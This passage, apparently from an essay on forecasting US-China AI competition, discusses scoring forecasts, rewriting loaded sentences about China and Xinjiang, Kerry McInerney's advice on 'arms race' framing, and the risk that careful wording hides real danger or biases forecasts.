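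Waiting until 2032 would do little to settle the argument. If no Chinese laboratory gets there first, the Brier scores would be 0.073 for the alarmed forecaster, 0.005 for the middle one and almost zero for the dismissive one, so the result would barely distinguish the last two. The middle forecaster could commit now to cutting the third input from 0.3 to 0.15 if the lag on Epoch's index exceeds 12 months at the end of 2027, which would lower the forecast to 3.6%. The same forecaster could also commit to raising that input if a Chinese model leads the index for three months.

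### Rewriting loaded sentences

Rhodium Group predicts that, as the United States uses harsher measures against Chinese AI, "a cornered China will hunt for leverage", possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The wording compares China to a trapped animal, but the prediction is serious. It could read: "If Washington tightens its controls and Chinese leaders think they have few options left, they will look for ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly around Taiwan." This version keeps the prediction and its cause, and makes clear that Chinese leaders would be making the decision.

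The second example is a made-up sentence about a real abuse: "The Chinese are using AI to hunt down Muslims." It blames more than a billion people for what a government does, and some of the Muslims are Chinese citizens. A better version is: "Police in Xinjiang have used a data system to pick out people for investigation, many of them Uyghurs, and the authorities have sent some of them to camps without trial." Human Rights Watch described the system in 2019 after reverse-engineering the phone app officers used with it. The revised sentence is a more serious accusation because it names the police, the place and what happened to the victims.

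Some sentences cannot be repaired this way. In February 2025 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). The United States and China were not at war. Sankar could have said that American and Chinese companies were competing and that both countries' armies wanted AI, but that is a different and much weaker claim.

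### McInerney's recommendations

Kerry McInerney ends *Yellow Techno-Peril* with advice for journalists, politicians and researchers. She asks them to consider whether "arms race" is accurate or necessary, and to look for other ways of describing relations between the United States and China. She cites Britain's invitation to China to its AI safety summit as one example of cooperation. She also asks them not to portray the two countries as irreconcilable civilisations, and to be careful not to treat Chinese people, in China or abroad, as part of the Chinese government. She calls for more research on race and the geopolitics of AI.

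The advice about people and governments is useful to any forecaster because it leads to the same question as naming the actor. The advice about "arms race" is harder to apply because people disagree about whether the phrase is accurate. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen points out that being first to build nuclear weapons mattered enormously during the Second World War but less clearly in the Cold War. He argues that "race" fits if AI will be a greater weapon than the atomic bomb and the two countries are already in a struggle for survival. He quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that a lead would be decisive and prefers to talk of winning "the AI future".

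Specialists disagree even about the word "rivalry". *The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo, 2026) summarises a panel at which some speakers accepted the word because both governments believe they are rivals. Samm Sacks replied that it "serves specific actors and specific interests", and both points can be right. An audience member complained that race and xenophobia had hardly come up all day, so McInerney's subject is still easy to leave out of a discussion of China policy.

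Her recommendations are about language, so a forecaster could follow all of them and still be wrong about chips. She also does not test whether more careful wording would reduce violence against Asian Americans or improve policy. Both seem possible, but the evidence in her article is about harm that has accompanied hostile language.

The most serious objection to careful language is that it may hide real danger. A writer afraid of sounding prejudiced might replace "the party-state imprisons people for their religion" with "concerns exist about governance in Xinjiang", which protects the government responsible. Separating companies from the state can also mislead, if readers conclude that Alibaba could refuse an order from Beijing. The forecaster should say that Alibaba is a private company with its own commercial interests and that the party-state can put heavy pressure on it.

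If investigators trace a hack to China but cannot tell whether criminals or the army carried it out, a forecaster could write that the attack came from China and give a 70% chance that the state ordered it. "China attacked us" would claim too much, and "unknown actors attacked us" would leave out the most useful clue.

Fear of giving offence can also bias a forecast. If the evidence supports a 30% chance that Beijing will blockade Taiwan within five years, a forecaster who publishes 15% to avoid being accused of Sinophobia is understating the risk.
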